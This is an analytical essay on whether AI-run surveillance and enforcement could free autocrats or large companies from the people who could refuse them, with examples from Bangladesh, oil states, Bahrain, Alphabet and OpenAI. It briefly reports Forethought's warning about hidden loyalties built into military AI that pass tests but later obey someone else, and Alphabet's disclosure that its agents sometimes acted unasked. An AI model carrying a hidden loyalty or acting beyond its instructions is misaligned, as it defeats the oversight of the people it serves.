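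The other staff can be estimated in the same way. At the alert rate assumed earlier, a country of this size gets 13,000 surveillance alerts a day. Checking them takes 380 reviewers, and sending two officers out for an hour after each one takes 4,550. If the state holds 5,000 prisoners and employs one person for every four, it needs 1,250 prison staff. The 300 technicians come from the original example. (These are all invented rates, chosen to show which groups remain.)

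| Staff | One operator per machine, officers make arrests | One operator per 100 machines, machines make arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 380 | 380 |
| Operators | 4,200 | 42 |
| Officers who follow up alerts | 4,550 | 0 |
| Prison staff | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Technicians | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 10,680 | 1,972 |

The middle column is closer to what machines can do in late 2026. In that column, the state has halved its police, but thousands of people could still stop the system by refusing to cooperate. Many of them now work in a few control rooms instead of on the streets. In the right-hand column, most of the remaining staff work in prisons. House arrest with electronic tags would reduce their number, if machines could also bring in people who cut their tags off.

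Amodei's concern applies to the 42 operators, whom a ruler could choose from his family and friends. But he would also need 300 skilled technicians, whom he could not choose as freely. More people could stop the machines from working than could order them to shoot, at least until machines can repair each other.

### Independence from the population, the police and foreign makers

A ruler could in principle become independent of his population and his police while still depending completely on foreign companies.

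A ruler is independent of the population at large if enforcement continues when ordinary people stop informing, enlisting and paying taxes. A small state can afford to replace informers with cameras and language models, and machines reduce the need for recruits. The ruler would still need income that doesn't come from his subjects' work, which some governments already have.

A state is independent of its own enforcers if enforcement continues when police and soldiers walk out. No state has achieved this independence for all its police work, because people still make the arrests and run the prisons. A ruler could achieve it sooner for a narrower task, such as keeping a crowd away from government buildings, which Hasina's army declined to do.

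Independence from foreign makers is much harder for a small state. It would have to produce its own chips, batteries, motors, cameras and software, or store enough of them to last. Very few countries could make all of these, and a country of five million probably couldn't. Its compute share doesn't measure this dependence. Even if each machine carried a chip with a tenth of an H100's computing power, 1,000 machines would add only 100 H100e, or about 0.0006% of the compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

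How soon a foreign maker's refusal takes effect depends on what the maker withholds. Suppose a quarter of the machines fail each year and the state needs at least 600 of its 1,000 to keep order. Without new machines or parts, the state falls below that number after 21 months. If half fail each year, it has about nine months. A reserve of 500 machines that do not wear out in storage would extend the 21 months to more than three years. But if the machines need a licence or an online service to run, the maker can stop them the same day.

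Russia's losses of ground robots suggest what happens when machines run short. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports Ukraine's claim that the losses forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, since the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count since 2022 is only 3,213. Russia still had soldiers to send, but a ruler who had dismissed most of his police would have to rehire people who no longer had any obligation to him.

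Foreign makers might also be able to control the machines. Forethought warns that developers or foreign adversaries could build secret loyalties into military AI, so that it passes its tests but later obeys someone else. Forethought considers this very difficult to do unnoticed with 2025 methods, but expects it to become easier. A small state that buys its software abroad is poorly placed to find a hidden loyalty. Its ruler might stop depending on his own soldiers but come to depend on a foreign government that can shut down his army or use it against him.

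### Whether foreign suppliers would protect the population

If police can no longer refuse to fire, a foreign supplier might still protect the population by refusing to supply the state. In some ways it is better placed to refuse than a soldier. The state cannot shoot it for disobedience, and if it is the only source of an essential part, it does not need anyone else to join in. Its employees, customers and home courts may also press it to stop supplying the state.

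However, a supplier's managers would be in another country, where they would read about the people their machines were used against rather than see them. Hossain thought that what the troops saw put pressure on their chief. The supplier's government may also want something from the ruler, as the United States did when it loosened its chip controls for the United Arab Emirates.

Outsiders may wait a long time before they act against a repressive state, as they did in East Timor. Stephan and Chenoweth recount that Indonesia invaded the territory in 1975 and that close to a third of the indigenous population died. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion in resolutions it did not enforce, and Western governments accepted the annexation. In 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession, and film of the massacre caused outrage abroad. But East Timor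 did not get a referendum until 1999, after a largely nonviolent movement inside Indonesia had brought down President Suharto. Strong foreign pressure on his successor probably mattered a great deal, but Indonesians had already weakened the government.

Stephan and Chenoweth also find that international sanctions had no significant effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. One of their explanations is that sanctions take resources from activists as well as from the government. An embargo on parts for armed machines would mostly avoid that problem, so it might work better than the sanctions in their data, but it would need every capable supplier to take part. Amodei notes that the Chinese government exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, and a ruler whom American companies refuse to supply could turn to Chinese ones.

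A common proposal for preventing concentrated power, made in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep access to frontier AI open to many parties. This makes it harder for one country or company to dominate, but it also gives a small autocracy more places to buy from, unless the democracies agree on whom to refuse.

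### Whether stronger states could contain the danger

The objection that a ruler of five million people is only a local danger is mostly right as far as other countries are concerned. His thousand machines would lose to any large army, and a stronger state could blockade him, disable his networks or remove him. War depends on relative strength, so the side with more compute, better models and more factories has the advantage. Amodei hopes that a coalition of democracies with a clear lead in powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Forethought likewise reserves its worst outcome, control over the rest of the world, for a coup in the country that leads in AI.

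Containing the state at its borders does little for the people who live there. To protect them, another state would have to intervene, and it may never see an obvious moment to do so. Amodei makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence, arguing that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any single event that calls for a response. A police force that buys a few hundred machines a year and doesn't replace the officers who retire would be just as hard to react to. By the time it fires on a crowd, outsiders can no longer hope that officers will refuse, because machines will have replaced them.

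Automation could also make intervention easier, because the intervening state would risk fewer of its own soldiers. That state would still have to want to intervene, and to govern the country or find someone who could, but these requirements have little to do with drones.

The danger might also spread, because a system that works for one state of five million people can be sold to others. Thirty such states would together have 150 million inhabitants, even if none of their rulers could threaten a neighbour. Stronger states would have to contain all of them, including useful allies and good customers.

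Bangladesh's much stronger neighbour, India, had considerable influence over its government. Hasina had lived in India for years after her father's assassination and had deep links with its political elite. As Paul and colleagues report, India's foreign minister told parliament that Delhi had urged dialogue throughout July, but the police went on shooting into August. It was the Bangladeshi army's refusal that left Hasina without protection, and India then took her in.

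## Oil states: rulers who needed few taxpayers or local soldiers before AI

A ruler who replaces his police with machines still depends on his people if their taxes pay for the machines. Governments funded by oil escaped most of that dependence decades before AI. Several of them rule small countries with a tiny share of the world economy, and some have filled their police forces with foreigners. Their history is probably the best evidence of how rulers behave when they need little from most of their subjects.

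### How oil income replaces taxes

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning: a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. (A rent is income well above what it costs to produce the thing sold.) Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states that receive the money directly and where only a few people take part in earning it (Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). Oil fits this definition well, but coffee doesn't, because many people have to grow it and buyers mostly pay them rather than the government.

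A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them. Historians of early modern England and France trace the demand for representation to kings' attempts to raise taxes. A ruler with oil can tax his subjects very little, so they have less reason to ask how he spends the money and little tax to withhold in protest. He can also win people over with jobs and subsidies, spend more on soldiers, or make merchants and associations so dependent on state money that no independent group forms.

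John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, however, found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for accountability. Heavy taxes produced revolts in the countryside, but hardly any pressure for democracy. If he is right, depending on taxes would have constrained the region's oil rulers less than European history suggests.

### Whom a ruler has to keep satisfied

Selectorate theory is a general account of whose support a ruler needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a Harvard Growth Lab talk about the theory, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the speaker says the leader must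 pay the coalition just enough that its members would not do better under a rival.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how cheap this can be. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters. A rival with the same income could promise each of them $1 million, but they can't be sure he would keep them once in power. If he could pick his own 1,000 from a selectorate of 100,000, each would have a 1% chance of a place, so his promise is worth about $10,000. The ruler can keep his supporters by paying each slightly more than that, or about $10 million in all, and keep the rest of the money. If he needed a million supporters, he could pay each at most $1,000, and he could probably please more of them by building roads and schools.

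A blocking group is one whose refusal stops the ruler by leaving him with too few supporters to form a winning coalition.

Outside income also changes what people beyond the coalition can demand. Freedom to meet and to publish helps people organise against a ruler, but it also helps them work and trade. A ruler who depends on taxes may therefore prefer to give way, because suppressing these freedoms reduces his revenue, while a ruler who depends on oil loses very little by suppressing them. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader's choice between suppressing and appeasing potential revolutionaries depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

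### The evidence on oil and democracy

Ross tested the link between oil and authoritarian rule with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by gross domestic product, and asked whether it predicted a state's score five years later on a democracy index from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria lost about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which is what the theory of the rentier state predicts.

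Ross's tests of the mechanisms were less conclusive. If oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary, then the apparent effect of oil should shrink once the calculation includes taxes. It shrank by 17% with taxes included, 7% with government consumption and 6% with military spending, so each left most of the association unexplained. He also reported in a footnote that oil lost its statistical significance when he allowed for fixed differences between countries, which in effect compares each country with itself over time.

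Oil states may differ from other states for reasons unrelated to oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 states that relied on oil or minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

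Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that most of it came from before governments received most of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of large international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The yearly chance that a country became democratic differs sharply between the two periods:

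| Period | Oil income below $100 per head | Oil income above $100 per head | Oil income above $500 per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, an autocracy without oil had a 56% chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, while a major oil producer had a 15% chance. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, as Haber and Menaldo found, but countries without oil changed much faster. Haber and Menaldo had mostly compared oil states with their own past rather than with those countries. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. They calculate that oil explains only about 3% to 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores among the producers it could have affected after 1984, so it is far from the main reason countries stay authoritarian.

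Later studies disagree. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers mistook the results of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Ross's estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60% when he controlled for other traits shared by the states of the Arabian Peninsula, which gives their argument some support. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from a consensus than they were a decade earlier.

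Whether anyone can remove a ruler is a better measure of his independence than whether his country becomes democratic, and the evidence on removal is more consistent. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) used the timing of giant oil and gas discoveries and found that a large one reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50%. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, found that oil protected autocracies from rival autocratic groups and raised military spending, which may deter coups. Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that income from sources other than taxes made both democracies and dictatorships more stable. Oil seems to help rulers mainly by paying for the loyalty of the people they still need.

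### Bahrain's foreign police

Bahrain, an island monarchy in the Gulf, had about 1.2 million inhabitants in 2011 and a GDP of about $29 billion, or 0.04% of the world's. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports equaled 45.6% of GDP in 1995, and oil at times brought in more than half of government revenue. Much of this income depends on Saudi Arabia, which pipes crude oil to Bahrain's refinery and operates Abu Safah, an offshore field whose output the two countries share.

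Bahrain's ruling Al Khalifa family belongs to the Sunni Muslim minority, while most citizens are Shia. ADHRB (2017), a group that campaigns for human rights there, cites research showing that Sunnis dominate the critical posts in the security forces. Nabeel Rajab, then president of the Bahrain Centre for Human Rights, says in Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain’s crackdown* (2011) that Shia could not join at all. Most citizens were not in the army, so they could not do what the Bangladeshi soldiers did in 2024.

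In early 2011, large protests by the Shia majority overwhelmed the Bahraini police. According to StrategyPage's *Bahrain Hires Pakistani Nukes* (2011), 1,600 police and paramilitary troops arrived from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in mid-March, and the number of foreign troops and police later passed 4,000. Bahrain also sent a delegation to Pakistan for a week to hire former soldiers as guards and anti-riot instructors. An official of the Fauji Foundation, which handled the recruitment, told The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, that 6,000 to 7,000 people had applied for 800 posts. Another official put the vacancies at 200 to 300. Either way, the government had at least seven applicants for each post, so it could quite easily have replaced a recruit who refused orders.

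The total number of recruits is uncertain. Militias Guidebook collects estimates ranging from 1,000 to 2,500 Pakistani recruits, while StrategyPage gives more than 3,000. Al Jazeera reports that the recruits enlarged the national guard and riot police by up to half. The Islamic Human Rights Commission, an advocacy group, says foreigners made up 90% of a special security force of more than 20,000, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

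Even by the lowest count of Pakistanis, they and the 1,600 who came in mid-March added one foreigner in uniform for every 460 inhabitants. Sheikh Hasina would have needed about 370,000 foreigners to match that ratio in Bangladesh. Importing a police force is therefore mainly an option for small states. Similarly, automating one takes less compute where there are fewer people to police.

Foreign recruits have fewer reasons to refuse orders to put down protests. They have no relatives in the crowd, and the government controls both their pay and their right to stay. During Bahrain's uprising, protesters chanted "The police are Pakistani", according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-servicemen ‘export’ mercenaries to the Middle East*, which suggests that they expected little sympathy from the police. The monarchy survived the uprising, but Bahrain's own Sunni forces also stayed loyal, so the case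 can't show that the foreigners made the difference.

### Dependence on buyers, foreign staff and protectors

Bahrain's rulers had little need of most of their citizens, but they relied on foreign oil buyers, foreign recruits and Saudi Arabia. Oil has many buyers, so no single customer can control a government by refusing to buy, though a fall in the world price hurts it as much as a boycott would. The recruits could go home, and Pakistan's government could have stopped its citizens from enlisting. Saudi Arabia was much harder to replace, because it provided both oil income and troops.

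The United States has a naval base in Bahrain, and the rulers' reliance on American protection affected whom they hired for their security forces. The NUS Middle East Institute (2018) reports that the ruling Al Khalifa family enlarged these forces after 2011, partly because they feared that another uprising might prompt the Americans to leave. Bahrain needed the extra forces to protect American personnel living outside the base and oil firms whose presence depended on American protection. The rulers could not find enough loyal recruits at home, so their dependence on the United States led them to depend on recruits from another foreign country as well.

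A few decisions in Riyadh, Washington and Islamabad to withdraw support could have had the same effect as thousands of Bahraini police officers refusing orders. None of the three governments made that decision. The Saudi government sent forces against the protesters because it did not want Bahrain's Shia majority to come to power, and the United States kept its base. A ruler can therefore be dangerous to his people while still depending heavily on foreigners, as long as those foreigners accept or favour what he does.

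### Whether AI would act like oil

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do most human work would give many governments and companies the incentives of a rentier state. Powerful actors now invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those actors' power by voting or rebelling. A state funds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies provided the revenue instead, the state would lose this reason, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

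Drago and Laine expect the curse to be taking hold once states rely on AI companies for revenue about as much as oil states rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, whereas corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022.

Not all oil states neglect their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small entourage kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, build welfare states to prevent one.

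Drago and Laine doubt that this would still happen with advanced AI, because a government that could detect nearly every threat early and use cheap drones against rebels would have much less to fear. For a small autocracy, this seems the most serious part of their argument, because the government would need only surveillance and force, not income from AI. A very small share of the world's compute may be enough for the surveillance.

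AI is less like oil as a source of income. Drago and Laine point out that, unlike oil, AI does not run out and keeps improving. But the price of a given level of AI performance falls so fast that a government with ageing chips and a free model would soon have little to sell. To keep earning, it would have to keep buying chips and stay close to the best developers in capability. Income from AI therefore depends on compute share and capability share much more than policing does.

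A state that hosts other companies' data centres would be more like an oil state of the 1950s, when foreign companies kept most of the profit, than a modern oil producer. Oil states changed that by nationalising fields that went on producing for decades, but a seized data centre would lose much of its value within a few years unless the government could get new chips and models.

AI could make a ruler more independent than oil has. The guards, engineers and officials a ruler pays with oil money can still refuse to work, but AI and robots could do some of their work. A small oil state could spend its oil money on machines that replace its foreign recruits. Bahrain's rulers, for example, would then no longer need former Pakistani soldiers, but they would still need Saudi Arabia, and they would also need chip and drone makers.

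Established democracies have coped with oil much better. Ross's model predicts that a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the democracy index score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Masi et al. (2024) find that resource rents weaken a state's capacity to tax, except where institutions constrain the executive. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which began producing it in 2019.

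Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but think few countries could copy it. Norway is a less reassuring example for AI than for oil, because its government still needed nurses, soldiers and tax officials after the oil money arrived, and a government with sufficiently capable AI might not.

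## Alphabet: the largest owner of AI compute and whom it still needs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close to the opposite of a small oil state. It owns more AI compute than any other company, but it depends on advertisers, engineers, chip factories, power companies and courts, any of which could seriously harm it by refusing to cooperate.

### How the estimate of a quarter was made

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's AI compute. About 3.7 million came from Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs, and 1.2 million from Nvidia chips. The 90% range for Google's total is 4.25 to 5.85 million, or 21% to 29% of the chips sold.

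For TPUs, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from estimates of how many exist and credits all of them to Google. For Nvidia chips, it combines analysts' estimates of each customer's purchases with Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, which gives Google roughly 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Because the largest buyers pay 5% to 10% less per server, Epoch AI then raises its estimate of Google's Nvidia chips by 3% to 6%.

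Crediting every TPU to Google made sense for 2025 but may not for later years. Broadcom, which helps Google produce the chips, planned to start selling them to other companies, including Anthropic. Google's share by ownership would then grow more slowly than the number of chips built to its designs.

Epoch AI's ownership figures run to the end of 2025, when the five largest American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Capital spending gives a rough idea of what has happened since. Alphabet spent about $90 billion in 2025. It expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. The increase for 2026 is about 120%, whereas the large cloud companies as a group were planning for around 70%. Google's share has therefore probably not fallen much and may have risen.

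### How much of it Google uses for frontier AI

Much of this compute does other work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much was running at the end of 2025 and how Google divided it. Half went to Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, according to Alphabet's chief financial officer. Epoch AI then assumes that models from Google DeepMind took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. Subtracting the rest step by step gives:

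| What is counted | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Google owned | 4.98 million | 25% of 20 million sold |
| Chips that were running | 3.42 million | 21% of 16 million running |
| Without compute for cloud customers' own work and other companies' models | 2.31 million | 14% |
| Without advertising, recommendations, maps and other non-frontier uses | 1.58 million | 10% |

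Part of the fall from 25% to 21% comes from different assumptions about how long installation takes. Epoch AI had earlier assumed a three-month delay for everyone and estimated that Google had about 4 million chips running, still a quarter of the world total. The last two rows depend on guesses about DeepMind's allocation. Its compute could have been from 1 to 2.5 million H100e, or 6% to 16% of the chips running.

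Alphabet would thus exceed a 20% threshold as an owner of compute but not as a frontier developer. Which figure matters depends on whether Alphabet would take back the machines it rents out. Taking them back would add about 1.1 million H100e to the compute it can use and hurt rivals such as Anthropic, which rents from Google. But it would break contracts with the customers who provide Alphabet's fastest-growing income.

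### Advertisers, cloud customers and investors

Alphabet's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, puts online advertising at more than 70% of revenue. The balance has since moved towards the cloud business, as the quarterly figures from Alphabet and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) show:

| Source of revenue | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
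|---|---|---|
| Google Search and related advertising | $63.1bn (55%) | $63.4bn (50%) |
| YouTube and partner-site advertising, subscriptions, apps, devices | $32.8bn (29%) | $33.0bn (26%) |
| Google Cloud | $17.7bn (16%) | $30.7bn (24%) |
| Everything else | $0.3bn | $0.6bn |
| Total | $113.8bn | $127.6bn |

Many advertisers can end their contracts at any time, so a mass refusal would cut revenue within days. Alphabet could probably still pay its staff and electricity bills for a year or more, but it would have to stop expanding. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in, mainly because it put $51.4 billion into data centres and other capital projects. Without search revenue, the shortfall would have been about $72 billion. Stopping all capital spending would have reduced it to $21 billion, and Alphabet would also have saved much of what it pays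 partners for sending it traffic ($16.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025).

Alphabet would also find it difficult to stop spending. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not yet begun. To meet these commitments, Alphabet needs its customers to keep paying for years.

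Alphabet needs advertisers as a group much more than it needs any one of them. It sells search ads by auction, so when one advertiser leaves, another takes its place. In a simplified auction where the winner pays its own bid, if the best bid for a click is $5.00 and the next is $4.80, Google loses only about 20 cents when the top bidder leaves. The price would fall sharply only if most of the bidders left.

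Cloud customers are fewer and larger than advertisers, but even a big one can account for little of the total. Meta's agreement to rent compute from Google is worth $10 billion over six years, which averages about 1.4% of Google Cloud's current revenue per year. Anthropic, whose share of the world's compute is growing, would be harder to replace because it has contracted for several gigawatts from Google and Amazon. But other customers would want the machines while compute is scarce. Cloud contracts also commit customers for longer than advertising does. Alphabet's backlog, the revenue it has contracted for but not yet earned, was over $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $567.7 billion by the third.

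AI could make Alphabet less dependent on advertisers by bringing in other customers, as it already does through the cloud business. But Alphabet would still need paying customers unless it used AI to produce most of what it now buys. Until then, it will probably depend less on its millions of advertisers and more on a smaller number of companies that rent AI, each with more bargaining power.

Investors have also become more important. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026 to pay for its AI expansion. In January, Class B shares, which have ten votes each and belong mostly to the founders, accounted for about 59% of the votes, so other shareholders could not remove management. They could still refuse to buy new shares, which would slow construction within months but leave existing data centres running.

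### Employees

Alphabet had 190,820 employees at the end of 2025, 4% more than a year earlier, while quarterly revenue grew by 18%. It also relies on contractors and on temporary staff employed by other firms. A group far smaller than the whole workforce could stop a particular part of the business.

If the sales staff walked out, most search advertisements would still run, because software handles the auctions. If the engineers who fix failures and security holes all left together, services might run well for some days and then break down increasingly often. If the researchers left, the effects would show only after some months. Their leverage would come partly from having somewhere else to work, as OpenAI's staff had in November 2023.

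AI can do a good part of the programming, so it will probably weaken the engineers' position first. Alphabet will find it harder to do without the technicians who replace cables and failed servers until robots can do this work. It is also unclear whether AI agents would be more dependable than the staff they replaced. As Rijo notes, Alphabet warns investors that in tests its agents have sometimes done things nobody asked for.

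### Chip makers and their suppliers

Google designs its TPUs, but Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Buying from Nvidia protects Google against a shortage of TPUs, and one analyst cited by Epoch AI believes such shortages have already forced it to buy Nvidia chips in large numbers. But these purchases do not reduce Google's dependence on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's leading chips.

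Alphabet tells investors that only a small number of qualified suppliers can make specialised AI chips and that competitors may claim those suppliers' capacity first. If TSMC stopped supplying only Google, the chips Google already has would keep running, but its share of the world's compute would fall from 25% to less than 8% within a year, assuming the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year. If TSMC stopped supplying everyone and the world total stopped growing, Google would keep its share of about a quarter even though it had lost its source of new chips.

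ASML's refusal would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC would still have the machines it has already bought. But those machines need spare parts and specialist maintenance, so ASML could eventually reduce TSMC's output by withholding these, even if it kept selling new machines. A loss of memory supplies would delay new AI chips as soon as stocks ran out.

AI can help Google design chips and improve a factory's yield, but it can't quickly replace the factory, the lithography machines and the thousands of suppliers behind them. A company with Alphabet's money might build some of this for itself over many years, but it would need a great deal of cooperation from the firms it wanted to become independent of.

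### Electricity, land and permits

At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's chips, 3.42 million H100e need about 3.4 gigawatts for the computing equipment, excluding cooling. That is roughly what 2.7 million American homes use on average. If a power company cut off a data centre, the site would stop once its backup generators ran out of fuel. But Google's sites are spread across many grids, so no single utility could switch off the whole company.

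A local authority that refuses a permit has even less immediate power, because the refusal affects only what Google has yet to build. Google can look for another site, much as it can find another advertiser. If most suitable places refused, growth would slow over several years. Alphabet already says that electricity, water and land increasingly constrain its expansion.

Alphabet has been paying to reduce its dependence on others. At the end of 2025, it had guaranteed up to $5.7 billion for suppliers buying equipment with long delivery times for its future power contracts, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*. By the third quarter of 2026, its guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment totalled $98.5 billion. Its own power stations would make Alphabet less dependent on the grid, but it would still need fuel or sunlight, spare parts and permission to build. AI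 can manage electricity use better and perhaps speed up planning, but local officials still decide whether Google may build.

### Courts and regulators

Two American judges have found that Google illegally maintained monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology. In the advertising case, the Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, its advertising exchange, and DFP, the system publishers use to manage their advertising space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes how Google had tied the two together and overcharged publishers. In September 2026 the judge refused to order a sale and restricted Google's conduct instead. The Justice Department did not rule out an appeal.

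The search case, which the government filed in 2020, has taken longer. The court later let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn that decision. A group of states wants the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it won by competing fairly. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

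Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American antitrust enforcers have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the courts have left Google with the means to keep harming competition. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, but the outcome does suggest that a dominant company can lose in court and keep nearly everything it was accused of misusing.

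European regulators have gone further in principle. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission believes only selling part of the advertising business would end the abuse. So far, the Commission's actions have mostly cost Google money. Alphabet recently paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software and set aside $1 billion for two more fines, which it is appealing. At its latest rate of operating profit, Alphabet earns $5.2 billion in about 12 days.

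Governments could do much more to Alphabet than impose fines of this size. A government can order a sale, close its market or cut off payments without Alphabet's agreement, and countries outside the United States provided about 52% of the company's revenue in 2025. Courts are slow because they hear evidence and allow appeals, but an executive order can take effect much sooner. The US Department of War, for example, could put pressure on Anthropic in 2026 without waiting for a monopoly trial. AI lawyers might help Alphabet win or delay more cases, but the company could ignore a final ruling only if nobody could enforce it.

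### Whether people who rarely act together can control Alphabet

These dependencies may give outsiders little control in practice. An advertiser who leaves in protest loses sales, while a competitor takes the space and Google loses little revenue. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a good salary and is replaced. Each might be glad if everyone refused to cooperate, but still have no reason to go first.

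People can nevertheless discipline a company without coordinating. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. When Alphabet published the third-quarter figure, its share price fell by more than 11% in after-hours trading, reducing its market value by over $280 billion. Investors sold because they feared that AI was taking business away from search.

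This kind of pressure works when a product gets worse or a better one appears, but it is much weaker when a company treats its own customers well and harms someone else. A shop that gets cheap, effective advertising from Google has little reason to leave if Google helps a government watch its citizens. The objection is therefore largely right about advertisers and users, and partly right about employees, who can at least talk to each other at work.

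It does not apply in the same way to TSMC, a power company or a court, each of which can act as a single organisation. Suppliers want Alphabet's money and would seldom refuse on their own, but a government can order several of them to stop at once without persuading millions of people to take part. Alphabet's dependence on others is therefore a check on the company mainly while some government is willing and able to use it. If Alphabet had that government's support, the same chip makers and power companies would probably keep supplying it.

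### Market power without the power to compel

Google has a good deal of power over people who need its services. Advertisers paid 4% more per click in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, yet the number of paid clicks rose 8%. Publishers have had to accept terms that a court found unlawful. But a publisher that rejects those terms loses income and does not face arrest, and it can complain to a court that has authority over Google.

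Alphabet already has the compute it would need to compel people. On the earlier estimate, watching the cameras of a country of ten million takes about 54,000 H100e, and Google's running chips could do this for more than 60 such countries. But Alphabet has no police to act on the results, and its staff, suppliers and home government could all stop it from trying to raise a force of its own.

A government already has police. If it rented those 54,000 H100e from Google for its cameras, it would use about 1.6% of the company's running chips, and the share of the world's compute that Alphabet owns would not change.

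## How OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly everyone at the company threatened to resign together, and he was back five days after his dismissal. By contrast, an engineer who resigns alone from Alphabet changes very little there.

### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

A nonprofit's board had the final say over OpenAI at the time and could dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November, four of the board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports their claim that he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left with him, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over for the weekend.

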